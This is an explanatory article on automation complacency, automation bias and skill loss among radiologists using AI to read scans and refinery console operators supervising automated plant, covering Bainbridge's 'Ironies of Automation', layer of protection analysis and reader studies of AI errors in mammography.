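# Automation complacency and skill loss in radiology and refinery control rooms

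## The two jobs and what has been automated in them

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Skill loss, or deskilling, is a decline in people's ability to do the work without the automation. Engineering psychologists were writing about both by the early 1980s, mostly with process plants and aircraft in mind. Both now matter in radiology departments, where doctors interpret scans with the help of AI software, and in refinery control rooms, where operators supervise computers that run the plant. In each, the employer counts on a person to catch the machine's errors and take over when it fails. Whether that person can do so depends a good deal on which parts of the work the machine already does.

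### A mammogram, from scan to report

In breast screening, a radiographer takes X-ray images of each breast, usually two views a side. The images join a worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their next case. A radiologist compares them with any earlier images, looks for masses, specks of calcium and distorted tissue, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. In some European screening programmes, a second radiologist then does the same independently. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this practice, called double reading, doubles the labour in a workflow where the vast majority of examinations are negative. When the two readers disagree, a third reader or a meeting usually decides. Chest CTs are handled in much the same way, except that one radiologist reads hundreds of image slices and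 writes a report for the doctor who requested the scan.

AI can enter this path at four points. Software can sort the worklist so that scans with a suspected emergency move to the front. *Implementation of AI in radiology* gives strokes and pulmonary embolisms (clots in the arteries of the lung) as the typical cases. The radiologist still reads every scan, so if the AI misses an emergency, that scan waits longer to be read. Software can also outline or score suspicious spots while the radiologist reads. In double reading, it can replace one of the two readers or pick out the examinations that need a second reader. Finally, it can clear normal scans alone, issuing the final report without a doctor looking at them.

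Radiology departments commonly use AI to mark findings on scans. In the UK, 75% of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to mark features on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. Only 11% used it to draft reports. The College gave no figures for worklist sorting or autonomous clearing alongside these. It also counted a department with one AI tool for one kind of scan the same as a department that runs AI on everything, so the share of scans that a British radiologist reads with AI could be far lower than 58%.

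Figures from elsewhere scatter widely, partly because they measure different things:

- In the United States, about 47% of 215 surveyed members of the Society of Breast Imaging had implemented cancer-detection AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.
- In Lombardy, 36.2% of 232 radiologists used AI daily in 2024, a survey that *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* summarises.
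- Across one network of 20 centres, 91% of radiologists had used AI tools between 2021 and mid-2025, most of them for bones and joints, as Antonopoulos reported for the Radiological Society of North America's daily bulletin.
- At South African training hospitals, Nciki and Hlabangana (2025), in *Perceptions and attitudes towards AI among trainee and qualified radiologists*, found nobody among 100 respondents who used it in daily practice.

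Counts of approved products are weaker evidence of use, because approval does not show that any hospital uses the product. Eadicicco reported for CNN in February 2026, in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are for radiology. The review *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine* counts 213 products with European approval and names detection tools as the most widely implemented.

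Replacing one of two mammogram readers with AI is still mostly confined to trials. The largest published result comes from a randomised trial of 105,934 women, summarised in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial supports "no worse" but does not establish a reduction. In England, two specialists still check each mammogram. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a trial that has begun recruiting and will test, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, whether most images need only one specialist. Yao and Chae describe a retrospective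 study of 30,724 examinations in Norway, which calculated that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist for a second reading would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

Some places permit AI to report normal scans without a radiologist, but the practice looks rare. ChestLink obtained European approval to report normal chest X-rays this way, according to MedImaging International's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* (2022). RSNA's *Using AI to Exclude Pathology on X-rays* reports that a Danish team later estimated that AI could handle more than 20% of all chest X-rays at its hospitals without a radiologist, but its lead researcher wanted a test in live use before wide deployment. Since December 2022 and March 2023 respectively, two English hospital trusts have run software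 that identifies normal chest X-rays. They deployed it as decision support, although the 2023 paper on them by Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues is titled *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*.

### A console operator's shift

The console operator runs one or more refinery units from a bank of screens, often for 12 hours at a stretch. Operators spend much of the shift watching trends, answering alarms, adjusting targets and talking by radio to field operators, who open valves and inspect pumps in the plant. According to *Automation, Operators and the bottom line* (Nimmo, 2007), console operators usually learn each of the field positions first, so they start the job with a mental picture of the equipment they control.

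The operator works with several layers of automation. The lowest is the control loop, in which a sensor measures something such as the level of liquid in a vessel, and a controller repeatedly compares the reading with a target and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. The computers that run these loops and raise the alarms make up the distributed control system.

Advanced process control adjusts the targets of many control loops together. At Petromidia, Romania's largest refinery, operators used to adjust temperatures, pressures and flows themselves. Now they set the product qualities they want, and the software recalculates the best settings every minute, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*. The owner calls it a digital autopilot and has had it on every installation at the site since 2020. This established refinery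 technology doesn't depend on recent AI, and it already removes most of the small adjustments through which operators once learned how a unit behaves.

Alarms call the operator back when a measurement leaves its normal range. An industry guideline, EEMUA 191, recommends no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady running. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. Engineers commonly set the threshold at more than ten in ten minutes. Emerson, which supplied Petromidia's alarm software, says the refinery went from over 2 million alarms a month to under 50,000. Averaged over the month, that is a fall from about 46 a minute to roughly one a minute across the whole site. The improvement is large if the supplier's figures are right, but a monthly average cannot show whether floods still occur, because a flood comes in the few minutes after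 something has gone wrong.

The last layer is automatic shutdown. Separate sensors and valves stop the unit, for instance by cutting its feed or fuel, when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. This layer protects against the faults its designers foresaw.

Refineries often switch from one crude oil to another, and in 2025 operators still made most of these switches manually, according to the *Q2 2025 Issue* of PTQ, a refining trade magazine.

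### How far AI has reached refineries

Recent AI systems in refineries either advise the operator or control the valves directly. Most public information about both kinds comes from the companies that sell or use them.

The best-known case of software advising operators is a pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which breaks down the heaviest residue of crude oil. Honeywell (2025), the supplier, announced that its software had forecast five potential events. The forecasts came on average 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, while Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) gives the weaker figure of "up to 12 minutes". To decide how far to trust the software, an operator also needs to know how often it forecast trouble that never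 came and how often it missed trouble that did, and five successes show neither. Chevron and Honeywell are also developing software that would suggest specific responses to alarms, under a plan from October 2024 described in BIC Magazine's *AI advances take safety to new heights*.

The strongest refinery example of direct control by AI is in Japan. ENEOS (2024) announced that AI had continuously operated a crude distillation unit, the column that first separates crude oil into products, at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. The system monitors 24 key operating factors, on a unit with as many as 930 sensors, and adjusts 13 valves at once, including during changes of crude. ENEOS claims better stability and efficiency than manual operation, and its claim to a "world's first" relies on a consulting firm's statement. The release gives no figure for how often operators intervene, which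 would be the most useful information here. A year earlier, the same partners, ENEOS and Preferred Networks, had put a butadiene unit in the site's petrochemical plant under AI control (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System*, 2023).

Other announcements concern neighbouring industries but are easily mistaken for refinery practice. Aramco and Yokogawa have AI agents controlling one unit of a Saudi gas plant, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. The existing control system and safety interlocks remain in place, and the companies report far fewer manual interventions. At a Japanese chemical plant, operators first typed the AI's recommended values into the control system themselves, and the AI acted directly only later, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's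 first" is now routine*. Honeywell's "autonomous control room", launched in June 2026, was a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026).

In that last announcement, the company promises that as veterans retire, AI agents will let less experienced operators run plants with comparable knowledge. ENEOS likewise wants to depend less on its technicians' varying skill. Both companies expect automation to substitute for experience, whereas the classic argument about automation holds that it increases the need for experience.

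### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, then at University College London, made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In her account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tasks consist of monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

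Operators take over manual control when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. The ability to judge how much to adjust and when fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator has to wait to see what each adjustment does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction.

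Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge, according to Bainbridge. The first is an understanding of how the plant behaves. Operators develop it through use and feedback, and retrieve it well only if they use it often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The second is awareness of the plant's present state, which takes time to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly has not had time to build this awareness.

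Bainbridge thinks monitoring is close to impossible, although it looks easier. She cites laboratory research on vigilance to argue that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms must therefore detect the faults, but it is then unclear who would notice if the alarms failed. Control loops can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for checking them.

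Bainbridge also argues that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, and that their successors cannot be expected to have those skills. She therefore calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Most of this is reasoning from a few studies, and some of it goes further than their findings. Control room operators have alarms, colleagues and other work, unlike people in laboratory vigilance experiments. Bainbridge also says the problem is smaller where alarms are frequent all day, because operators get plenty of practice in controlling and thinking about the process. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to plants that run smoothly. The claims about fading skill can be tested by checking whether people who could once control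 the process do it worse after long monitoring.

### Four terms, with an example from each workplace

In *automation complacency*, a person looks barely or not at all. A radiologist whose software has caught every brain haemorrhage for a year might start to skim the head scans it leaves unmarked. Bainbridge mentions an old remedy in control rooms, which is to make operators keep a log, but notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

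*Automation bias* means acting on an automated suggestion, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence that it is wrong. The person may look carefully and still defer to the machine. Knowable Magazine cites a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when influenced by incorrect AI predictions. In a refinery, an operator with this bias would see a vessel's level climbing on the trend display but leave it alone because no alarm had sounded. Usage varies, and the magazine applies "complacency" to trusting an AI's false negative even when the disease is visible on the scan.

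*Skill loss* would show in a radiologist who used to find small lung nodules unaided and finds fewer of them on a day when the software is down. In a refinery, it would show in an operator like Bainbridge's former expert, who takes over and makes the process oscillate. In medicine, skill loss has been discussed much more than it has been measured. For *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) searched the literature systematically and included 22 articles: interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. They concluded that systematic evidence on how, when and for whom deskilling happens is still lacking.

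*Failure to acquire skill* means never learning to do the task unaided because the automation was there from the start. Natali and colleagues call it "upskilling inhibition" and worry most about trainees, such as a resident who has never read a mammogram without the software's marks on it. Refinery operators are in the same position if they joined after advanced process control was installed and have never controlled a column themselves using its temperatures and flows. Testing skill before and after automation cannot detect this problem, because these people have never done the task without it.

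None of the four terms covers bad system design. An operator who gets a hundred alarms in a few minutes and misses the one that matters may be attentive and highly skilled, and retraining would not fix the cause.

### Where the jobs part

Radiologists still judge most cases. They read the scan and sign the report whatever the software has marked, and the American breast radiologists in AuntMinnie's report used AI mainly to support their own decisions. They therefore practise reading every working day, but they may stop practising unaided reading. A department can lose that skill without anyone noticing, because the daily work looks the same.

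A console operator may go months without having to take over a unit because of a fault the automation cannot handle. Start-ups, crude switches and small upsets give some practice, but these harder cases come without warning. Unlike a scan, which stays the same while the radiologist thinks, the unit keeps changing while the operator works out what is wrong.

The two jobs could become more alike if software clears normal scans on its own, instead of only marking findings for a radiologist who still reads every case. The software would then take over the easy cases, which is the step Bainbridge's argument starts from.

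## Stating what the person must do when the automation fails

A usable instruction for handling an automation failure specifies the sign the person will see, the action to take, the evidence to check and the time available. These details differ for a silent error, a false alarm, a gradual drift and a complete outage. An instruction such as "catch the machine's errors and take over when it fails" is too vague to test or to train for.

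### What the person sees, and what they must do about it

In a silent error, the automation is wrong and nothing draws attention to it. For a radiologist, this happens when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked. The radiologist has to search the whole image as if the software had not run, relying on that image and any earlier ones. RSNA's *AI false negatives in breast cancer* summarises a review of 1,097 breast cancers, of which the AI missed 14%. Radiologists judged 62% of those misses actionable, so for the rest even a careful search might have found too little to act on. Radiologists choose how long to search, but nothing prompts them to take longer when the AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a reader study in which they spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without AI marks.

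The refinery equivalent is a stuck level gauge. Lieberman's *Averting dangers of automated controls* describes how this happens, and its best-known case is the Texas City explosion of 2005. Many gauges calculate the liquid level from the pressure difference between a low point and a high point on the vessel. Once the liquid covers the high point, both pressures rise together and the difference stops changing. The display can then stay at 90% while the liquid climbs another 100 feet. A perfectly straight line on the trend display is the clue that the gauge is stuck.

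Lieberman's remedy is to switch the level control to manual and calculate the height from other pressure readings. To find the feet of liquid above the gauge, the operator subtracts the pressure at the top of the tower from the pressure at the gauge, both in pounds per square inch, then multiplies by 2.31 and divides by the liquid's specific gravity. A difference of 20 psi in naphtha with a specific gravity of 0.7 would mean about 66 feet. The time the operator has to act depends on the space left in the tower and how fast it is filling. If there is room for 30 cubic metres and the tower gains two a minute, the operator has 15 minutes.

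An operator may have evidence that an instrument is wrong and still not act on it. Lieberman admits that he made this mistake in 1980 while starting up a sulphur unit. A young engineer told him that the tube inlets were glowing yellow, a sign that they were near 3,000°F, but his instrument showed 1,800°F, so he told her to turn up the gas. The instrument read low because its probe reached only halfway through the brick lining. The resulting damage shut the unit for two weeks. He now switches to manual whenever an instrument contradicts what he can observe.

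When an alarm is false, the person must instead establish that nothing is wrong and then leave things alone. A radiologist checks the AI's mark against the other view and earlier images, and dismisses it if they show nothing suspicious. A console operator compares the alarm with related measurements or sends a field operator to look. The operator has no more time for this than for a genuine alarm, because the two look the same at first. Extra alarms use up that time even when they are accurate. *Operator performance advances enable safer operations* (Lee and Olsen, 2025) gives the example of an upset that sets off 20 alarms but needs only two actions.

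Gradual drift is the hardest failure for a radiologist to notice while reading scans. An update to the AI or to the mammography machine can change how often the software misses cancer, but no single scan reveals this. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook such a change once they are used to good performance. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. This makes the department responsible for detecting drift, and the time between tests determines how long drift can go unnoticed.

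A refinery level gauge can become inaccurate without breaking. A technician calibrates it for a liquid of a certain density. In Lieberman's example, if the naphtha later becomes 10% lighter, a true level of 80% appears as 72%. The operator needs a second instrument or a density measurement to detect the error. In their PTQ article, Lee and Olsen recommend bar charts that show a measurement leaving its normal range before the alarm sounds. These help when the process drifts, but a chart that uses a faulty gauge will also be wrong.

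A radiologist can easily recognise a complete outage if the screen clearly shows it. The radiologist then reads the same images unaided, and how soon this must happen depends on the patient's condition. A suspected stroke cannot wait, while a screening mammogram usually can. If crashed software leaves an image unmarked, just as it would after finding nothing, the radiologist cannot tell from the image that the software has failed.

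An operator who loses the distributed control system loses the controls and most of the information about the unit's condition. The operator still has local gauges, field operators on the radio and the automatic shutdown system, and must decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to hold the unit steady by hand or shut it down. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), therefore wants sites to define how far their alarm systems would survive a shared failure such as a loss of power.

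### How refineries count the operator as a safeguard

Refineries and chemical plants use layer of protection analysis to quantify the operator's duty. Analysts choose an event that could start an accident and estimate how often it occurs. They list the safeguards that could each stop the accident alone, and assign each a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. They then multiply the event's frequency by these probabilities. According to *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), they compare the result with a target frequency.

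One of these safeguards is often an operator who responds to an alarm. For a well-designed system, HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that the operator fails to take the correct action. The lowest probability it allows is 0.01, and only where a site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps them under review.

Suppose an upset that could burst a vessel happens once every ten years. The relief system, which vents excess pressure, fails 1 time in 100. The operator fails 1 time in 10.

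0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. If the operator actually fails 1 time in 2, the rate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005 a year, or one accident in 2,000 years. A company with a limit of 0.0001 a year would then need a relief system that fails only once in 500 demands.

The 0.1 applies only under certain conditions, the most basic of which is enough time to respond. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out before the plant's condition escalates. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* presents a tool for checking whether the 0.1 is justified, with separate estimates of the time to decide and the time to act. If the operator needs three minutes to decide and a field operator needs eight to reach and close the valve, an alarm that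 leaves ten minutes deserves no credit as a safeguard. The person must also be physically able to do the job, and *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) points out that operators almost always have other tasks under way when the alarm sounds.

The safeguard must also be independent of whatever caused the upset. To ensure this, Purdue University teaches that analysts may not credit the operator more than once, and that they may not count equipment from a control loop as a safeguard if that loop's failure caused the upset.

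Operators must be trained for the credit to apply, but Purdue's rules don't count training as a safeguard in its own right. According to HSE's summary, the EEMUA 191 guideline calls for a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and for operators trained in it, when a site relies on an alarm to reduce risk more than tenfold. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) goes further and recommends drills, simulations and tests that directly measure how often operators fail.

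HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the sensor, the alarm and the valve or other equipment the operator uses as part of the safeguard, along with the operator. If the operator fails 1 time in 10 and the equipment 1 time in 50, the safeguard fails about 12% of the time. An operator who only just meets a failure probability of 0.1 is therefore not enough for the whole safeguard to meet it, because the equipment can also fail.

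### Objections to the figure

The main complaint about the 0.1 figure is that hardly anyone has measured it at the plant where they use it. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reviews the analyses that British fuel storage sites sent to regulators after a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield in 2005. Some gave an operator error rate of only 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of HSE's typical figure. One engineer said his company had always used its values and that he did not know where they came from. Other studies took theirs from a handbook whose sources included older work on American nuclear power stations. No site listed a human factors specialist among its analysts.

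Chambers and Pearson consider the handbook's recommended generic values reasonable for most applications, provided that the site has relevant management systems. But they report that an operator's reliability can vary a good deal from hour to hour with fatigue, illness, stress, experience and complacency, so a long-run average may be a poor guide to a particular night shift. Sites could replace the generic numbers with their own measurements, but *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* reports that the need for validation has been a "show stopper" for many companies.

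HSE itself took a stricter position after the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes its recommendation that ultimate plant safety should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. On that view, an operator response rated at 0.1 can support other safeguards but should never be the last one.

Chambers gives the average probability that equipment will fail on demand as the rate of undetected dangerous failures multiplied by half the time between tests. A valve with 0.02 such failures a year has a probability of 0.01 if technicians test it every year, and 0.05 if they test it every five years. But analysts give the operator a fixed error probability, with no term for the time since the operator last practised. Chambers asks how anyone would establish that operators remain as reliable as first estimated. If Bainbridge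 is right that control skills fade without use, an operator whose error probability was 0.1 at the end of training may be more likely to err after five quiet years, but the calculation will still use 0.1.

### The same sum for a radiologist

A similar calculation gives the number of cancers that slip past both the AI and the radiologist:

missed cancers = N(1 − s)(1 − c)

Here N is the number of cancers among the people scanned, s is the AI's sensitivity, and c is the share of AI misses that the radiologist catches. With 100 cancers and a sensitivity of 0.9, the AI misses 10. If c is 0.71, the radiologist catches 7.1 of them and 2.9 are still missed. If c is 0.39, 6.1 are still missed, so the number of missed cancers more than doubles even though the AI is no worse.

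Both values of c come from one small study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), in which ten readers interpreted 14 AI misses, first without the AI and then with it. The example is therefore illustrative, and 6.1 is not a forecast for any department. The formula also leaves out cancers that the AI marks but the radiologist wrongly dismisses.

How many of the AI's misses radiologists catch depends as much on the cases as on the radiologists. In a review summarised by RSNA, the AI had a sensitivity of 0.86, and radiologists judged 62% of its misses actionable. If radiologists could catch no more than that 62%, both they and the AI would miss at least 5.3 of every 100 cancers, however carefully the radiologists looked.

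### Why separate failure rates mislead

Multiplying is correct only if the second number is the person's failure rate when the machine has already failed. Using the person's ordinary failure rate instead is an easy mistake. Suppose a radiologist finds 85% of all cancers unaided. Applying that rate to the 10 cancers that the AI missed gives an estimate of 1.5 missed by both, which is lower than either result above.

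One reason is that some cancers are hard for both radiologists and AI to detect. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines what would happen if AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. The AI would have cleared 223 women with cancer, and radiologists in standard care had also missed 82 of them. If those radiologists missed, say, one cancer in ten overall and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have missed about 22 of the 223.

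The other reason is that the person's checking changes with the machine's output. The difficulty of the scans cannot explain the fall from 0.71 to 0.39, because the same people read the same scans both times. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar result for a larger set of 379 cancers. After double reading and discussion, radiologists found 307 without AI and 284 with it. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found. Separate failure rates could never predict this, because they imply that an extra checker can only reduce the number missed. The AI did help the radiologists recognise healthy cases, with specificity rising from 67% to 86%.

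Dependence can also help the patient. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion from AI as after a wrong one from a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a human) because the AI called too many healthy cases positive. A department cannot safely take its value of c from a hospital that uses AI differently.

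Refinery analysts wrongly assume that errors are independent, both for people and for equipment. In one study that Chambers and Pearson describe, a second operator checked the first one's tank reading by dipping the tank. The analysts gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But two people who work together at one site influence each other, and the official guidance on fuel storage warns that a second check may add little or nothing.

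Lieberman reports that in 1975, on his daily round of an alkylation unit, he noticed a local gauge reading 450 pounds per square inch on a tower designed for 360. The pressure controller and the high-pressure alarm took their readings from the same point on the tower. A corrosion inhibitor had plugged both that point and the relief valve, so the alarm could not alert the operators in the control room. Because one chemical had disabled all three devices, an analyst who multiplied their separate failure rates would have wrongly judged this almost impossible. Lieberman afterwards moved the alarm to a different point on the tower.

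According to Chambers, HSE tries to guard against such cases by refusing credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, uses a valve that belongs to another safeguard, or has other tasks. Taken literally, the last test would disqualify most console operators, since they nearly always have something else to do. A separate sensor also does not help with complacency, because an operator who has seen the control system work well for years may still check less.

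### Testing the claim against the control room's staffing

HSE also commissioned a method for checking whether staff could do what a risk analysis requires of them. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) developed it in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* because chemical sites were cutting operating staff. It assesses whether a team can detect an incident, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time. The method identifies staffing that is too low but does not calculate the right number of people, and a site that fails may be able to fix the problem without hiring.

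The first part is a physical assessment with eight decision trees of mostly yes-or-no questions. They test six principles:

- Skilled operators supervise the process continuously and can intervene.
- Distractions such as phone calls and nuisance alarms are few.
- The information for diagnosis and recovery is accessible, correct and intelligible.
- Communication between the control room and the field is reliable.
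- Staff who must help can arrive in time.
- Others handle jobs such as calling the emergency services, so that operators can concentrate on recovery.

The assessors apply the trees to the worst scenarios, judged by both their consequences and the operator's workload. In one tree, they establish whether the console operator ever goes into the field, the longest they stay there, and whether a scenario could become unrecoverable within that time. They also consider what happens if the operator falls over or gets held up by a problem in the plant, and how an alarm would reach them. The site fails if it has neither a reliable alarm route nor a robust justification.

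The second part has twelve "ladders" on topics such as fatigue, teamwork and training, each with a line separating acceptable from unacceptable practice. At the bottom of the training ladder, new operators learn informally from their peers. Higher up, all operators get regular refresher training on major hazards, and anyone who covers for the console operator must spend a minimum time at the console each month. Near the top, all operators regularly practise major hazard scenarios on a simulator or in desktop exercises.

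Brabazon and Conlin recommend an assessment team that includes experienced and inexperienced operators from different shifts. The team should check before any staffing change that the rating will not fall, and repeat the assessment within six months after the change. HSE's *Human factors* page on staffing lists the method as essential guidance, and the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* later extended it to automated plant.

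Brabazon and Conlin judged the method practical and hard to manipulate after trials at industrial sites. It checks the conditions behind the 0.1 but doesn't measure the probability of failure itself, and an operator who is present, rested and up to date with training may still misdiagnose the fault. But one failed condition can be enough to overturn the claim. Suppose the operator in the refinery example spends up to 20 minutes in the field without a pager, and the vessel can pass the point of recovery in 12 minutes. During the longest absences, the operator's chance of failing is close to 1, and the expected accident rate is 0.001 a year, ten times the figure in the plant's risk analysis.

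## Testing whether radiologists catch the AI's errors

In the basic test, the same radiologists read the same scans twice, once with the AI's output and once without it. Researchers pick scans for which they know the right answer, either from a biopsy or because a later scan was still clear. They include a known number that the AI got wrong, and count how many of those each radiologist gets right with and without the output.

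If radiologists using AI find only four in ten of the cancers it missed, the AI may have misled them, or those cancers may be almost invisible. Having radiologists also read the scans without AI is essential for telling which explanation is right. The two sessions should be weeks apart so that readers forget the scans. Half the readers should start with AI and half without, because otherwise anything else that changes between sessions, such as practice or boredom, looks like an effect of the AI.

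An ordinary worklist contains too few AI errors to test whether radiologists catch them. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer and the AI misses 14% of cancers, as in the review of 1,097 cancers described earlier. The AI would then miss about one cancer in every 1,200 mammograms, so a test with 14 misses would need nearly 17,000 mammograms. Researchers therefore add extra cancers and AI errors to the test set, which makes cancer far more common than in ordinary work and the AI wrong far more often.

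### The older mammography software

Radiologists were using computer-aided detection (CAD) on mammograms long before the current AI. CAD marks areas that might be cancer and leaves the reader to judge them. In a British trial of one such product, R2 ImageChecker, 50 readers (radiologists, radiographers trained to read mammograms and breast clinicians) each read 180 mammograms with and without the software. The software made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity. But it missed only about 16 of the cancers in the set, too few to show how readers behaved when it failed.

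In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) put together 60 mammograms, including 30 cancers, to test whether readers would catch the software's errors. By the count in their methods section, the software had failed on 20 of the cancers, either marking nothing or marking the wrong place. They kept the set otherwise similar to those in the trial so that the 20 readers, who had all taken part in it, would not notice how much worse the software was doing. With the software, the readers recalled only 52% of the cancers on average.

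The cancers might simply have been hard to see, so the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the software. Those readers found significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. The researchers planned this comparison only after seeing the first result, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. But qualifications do not obviously explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

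Readers in this experiment were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's marks. If they did, looking first without the software did not fully protect them from its errors.

A later analysis suggests how the original trial could have found no average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to its data and measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's skill as

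sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who cannot tell cancers from healthy cases scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then fitted two equations, one for reading with the software and one for reading without it, that use difficulty and skill to predict how likely a reader is to recall a cancer. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the software.

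The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) for the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers. It lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points (confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) for the six most skilled readers on the 15 harder cancers. That is about 32 more cancers recalled in 1,980 readings and 13 fewer in 90, so an average over all readers and cancers would hide the loss.

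The best readers lost most because they would have found more of the faint cancers on their own. A weaker reader who would have missed a faint cancer anyway cannot do worse when the software fails to mark it.

The result for the top six is uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues call their method exploratory, and they chose the group boundaries after seeing the pattern in the data. They also ranked readers by their unaided scores, and people picked for an unusually good score tend to do less well the next time, whatever tools they use. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because skill was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity. But the p-value for that correlation was 0.08, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

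In routine American practice, the software does not seem to have helped on average. Lehman and colleagues (2015) analysed a large national database of digital screening mammograms and found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy with CAD, as reported in *CAD Plus Digital Mammography No Better than Radiologist Alone*. They concluded that continuing to pay extra for it was not justified. This average result fits Povyakalo and colleagues' account, in which the software's benefits and harms cancel out, but it would also occur if radiologists had mostly ignored the software's marks.

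### Wrong advice from a simulated AI

CAD only marks places to look at, but newer AI can also suggest a conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that conclusion is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for breast imaging findings. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

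RSNA (2023) gives the sizes of the three groups in its press release. The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years' experience.

| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

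The AI gave wrong suggestions for 12 mammograms, so these percentages mean that a typical inexperienced radiologist rated two or three of them correctly and a typical very experienced one rated five or six correctly. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. Their average score on the researchers' measure of this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

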